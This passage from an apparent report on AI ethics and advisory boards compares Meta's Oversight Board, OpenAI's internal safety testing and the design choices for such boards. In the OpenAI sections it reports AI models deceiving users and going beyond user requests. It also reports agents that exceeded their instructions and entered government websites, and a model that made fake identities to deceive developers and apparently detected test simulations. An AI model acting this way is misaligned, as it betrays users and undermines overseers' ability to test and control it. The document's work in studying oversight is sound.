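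The last explanation is that advice changed decisions when it was attached to a release gate. Microsoft fits best, though imperfectly. It had adopted Aether's criteria for special reviews in 2017, so it already had a process for examining the police agency's request. But it made the reviews a formal gate only after the sale it describes, and it has not published a clear example of the gate stopping a product since. The UK AI Security Institute fits worst, because it got OpenAI's safeguards repaired without having a guaranteed place in the company's release process.

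The West Midlands arrangement falls between the two. The Lab had to submit its projects to the committee, but the chief constable could reject the committee's advice. Some staff nevertheless left finished tools unused while they waited for the committee's permission, so a compulsory review can evidently delay deployment even when the advice is not binding.

None of the five explanations is enough by itself. Reviewing a specific product comes closest to being necessary, and making that review compulsory prevents the host from choosing what its advisers see, which the other explanations don't address. Cost may explain as much as any of them. Companies readily fixed bugs and changed buttons, and even the three cancellations each affected a single tool or sale, not a main line of business.

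### Surviving is not the same as having influence

Axon's board and DeepMind Health's panel both changed products, but neither body still exists. The National AI Advisory Committee still exists but is not known to have changed any. Ranking the three by how long they lasted would therefore put the committee ahead of two bodies that achieved more.

Most closures had little to do with the quality of the advice. Google reorganised its health business, British ministers reorganised their departments, and a new American president got rid of his predecessor's committees. Axon's board was different because its members left over a decision they opposed.

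An advisory body can also survive but lose some of its function. Aether no longer runs the reviews that gave it influence over sales. The US testing centre has kept its staff and most of its work, but it has stopped publishing assessments of unreleased American models. The West Midlands committee has the best record so far on both survival and function, with a documented cancellation and a wider remit than it started with.

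### Meta's Oversight Board

Secure funding can help a body survive, and few have more of it than Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020. In 2024 Meta promised the board at least $30 million a year for three years, whereas DeepMind gave its health reviewers £50,000 a year. In May 2026 Meta agreed to pay for the board through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). Meta's money goes into a trust, which makes it harder for the company to cut off the board after an unwelcome ruling.

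When a user appeals over a post, the board's ruling on whether Meta should remove or restore it is binding. The board can also recommend changes to the rules for billions of users, but Dawn notes that these recommendations are not binding. On general policy, the board is therefore as advisory as the bodies in the table.

The Oversight Board stands apart for its follow-up. Meta replies publicly to each recommendation and reports on its progress, and the board asks for proof before it accepts that Meta has carried one out. The board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* reports 317 recommendations since 2021 and classes 74% of them as implemented, in progress, or described by Meta as work it already did.

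Only the first group in that percentage can count as completed advice, and Meta might have been planning those changes anyway. The percentage also includes recommendations in progress, which may never be finished, and recommendations for things Meta was already doing, which did not change its decisions.

Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). In an appendix, Meta sorted 89 of them by type and status.

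| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 43 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 | 89 |

Meta had completed half of these transparency recommendations but only 14% of those on policy, which suggests that it finds explaining its rules easier than changing them. These percentages are not success rates for the whole period since 2021, because the other 237 recommendations presumably reached a final status in earlier reports.

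Some completed changes are substantial. In 2024 Meta adopted a recommendation to label content created or altered with AI, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Turner also credits the board's guidance with more specific notices to users whose posts Meta removes after a government complaint. Over one year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

A duty to respond makes a company's refusal visible and keeps the advice from being lost, though the company can still disagree. The West Midlands committee was promised reasons, but it often could not tell whether the police had done what they agreed to do.

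Meta must answer the board's recommendations, but it does not have to consult the board before every important decision. In January 2025 it announced that it would replace its American fact-checkers with Community Notes, which let users add context to posts. The board agreed only later that year to advise on expanding the notes to other countries. Axon's board had the same problem with the school drone. Dawn reported that Meta's board has also admitted to frustrations in its work.

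### The model that OpenAI's own tests stopped

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users asked without checking with them, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

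NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes OpenAI's decision to concerns raised by its own researchers. It calls this a delay, while other reports call it a cancellation. Both descriptions fit, because OpenAI dropped this version but said it would build later ones on the same base model.

This is better evidence of influence than almost anything in the table. The findings were specific, OpenAI had them before the launch, and it reversed a plan with a set date. Stopping also had serious drawbacks for OpenAI. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and some users threatened to switch to Anthropic.

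But OpenAI faced other pressures. A week earlier, it had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites. Technology executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. These events may have made OpenAI more cautious about a borderline result, but the test results better explain why it held back this particular model.

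#### Whether anyone outside took part

There is no public evidence that an outside body influenced the decision. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) calls it "seemingly unilateral". The UK AI Security Institute published a critical report on the same day, but it was about GPT-6 Astra, the earlier version already on sale. The institute may have tested the new model privately, but neither it nor OpenAI is known to have said so.

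OpenAI has a body that could have ordered the delay. In September 2024 Peters reported that its Safety and Security Committee would have the authority to hold back a model until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's four named members included Zico Kolter, its chair, and Paul Nakasone. It is part of OpenAI's board of directors rather than an outside adviser, and its authority to hold back a model means it is not advisory-only. News reports about GPT-6.1 Astra do not establish whether the committee used that authority.

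This was the second time in two months that internal tests had changed OpenAI's plans. In August the company told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model that became GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. On 3 September it released the model with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

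Unlike most ethics boards, internal testers can examine a model long before launch, measure its behaviour and compare the result with a standard the company has already accepted. OpenAI's well-being council could only predict what adult mode might do to people, and an executive can dispute a prediction more easily than a failed test.

But the company also decides what counts as failure. Jackson argues that no private company should make this decision alone, because each one profits from having the best model on the market and a rival may be less careful. The case of GPT-6 Astra supports this argument. OpenAI judged the model safe enough to sell, and the UK institute then found that in simulations it carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in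 a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

### Five design choices for an ethics board

Schuett and colleagues would not expect an ethics board to replace tests like OpenAI's. They see a board as an additional layer of defence that mostly supports, complements or duplicates what others in the company already do. They do not recommend one best design, and divide the problem into five choices:

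- **Responsibilities.** A board could advise the directors, oversee releases, help to assess risks, review how the company manages them, interpret its ethical principles or receive complaints from whistleblowers.
- **Legal structure.** It could be a separate organisation with a contract or a part of the company.
- **Membership.** Somebody must decide who appoints members, how they leave, what they know, how much time they give and what they earn.
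- **Decisions.** The board needs voting rules, and the company must decide whether to be bound by the results.
- **Resources.** Members need money, information and perhaps their own experts.

The cases support the paper's view that insiders learn more and outsiders can speak more freely. Aether's members saw GPT-4 early, while Axon's advisers could condemn the company without risking their jobs there. According to the paper, an outside board is also likely to be a more credible commitment, partly because a contract can bind the company. With the possible exception of DeepMind's 2014 board, none of the outside corporate panels is known to have had such a contract. Axon's only commitment was a set of written principles, which it broke without any known legal penalty.

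Their advice on membership is less convincing. They suggest that a special committee should often choose the first members, since a bad choice can destroy a board, as happened with Google's council. But Mustafa Suleyman picked DeepMind Health's reviewers himself, and they still criticised the company in public. Their emphasis on seniority is also doubtful, since the Homeland Security board had some of the most senior people in the industry and is not known to have changed any product.

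Schuett and colleagues want rules to stop a company from removing a member over a substantive decision. None of the hosts in these cases is known to have done that, but they closed the whole body or let every member's term run out. A guaranteed minimum life for the board would have addressed this more common danger.

According to the paper, a company can use direct funding as leverage, so an arrangement like Meta's trust is preferable. That is reasonable, but direct payment did not prevent dissent at Axon. The paper also expresses doubt about boards hiring their own experts, because the company could commission the same work. However, the panel hired the ergonomics consultants who criticised DeepMind's alert button, although DeepMind could have hired them itself.

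The cases support the claim that apparent formalities can matter. The EU group's consensus rule let a minority keep "red lines" out of the group's guidelines. Axon's board voted, so the public could later see that two-thirds of its members had rejected even the milder drone.

The cases also bear out a warning from Schuett and colleagues that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they relied on a board to do it. In the West Midlands, the team behind the violence tool cited the existence of oversight as an argument for its software.

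These cases don't test the paper's claim that binding decisions are likely to be more effective, because none of the thirteen bodies is known to have had the power to block an ordinary product launch. Meta's board can overrule the company, but restoring a post costs the company far less than cancelling a product.

Two later studies add evidence from inside such boards: Friedman and colleagues' 2023 account of Axon's drone vote and Oswald and colleagues' 2024 study of the West Midlands committee. The researchers had access that an outsider would struggle to get, but each study's lead author had served on the board it examined, so neither study is a fully independent test.

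The West Midlands study highlights what happens after launch, which the five choices largely leave out. Schuett and colleagues treat the decision to release a model as one of the most important points to intervene. But the police force's offender tool proved much less precise in a later evaluation, with no recorded comment from the committee. A board that reviews a product only once, however early and carefully, would miss a decline like that.
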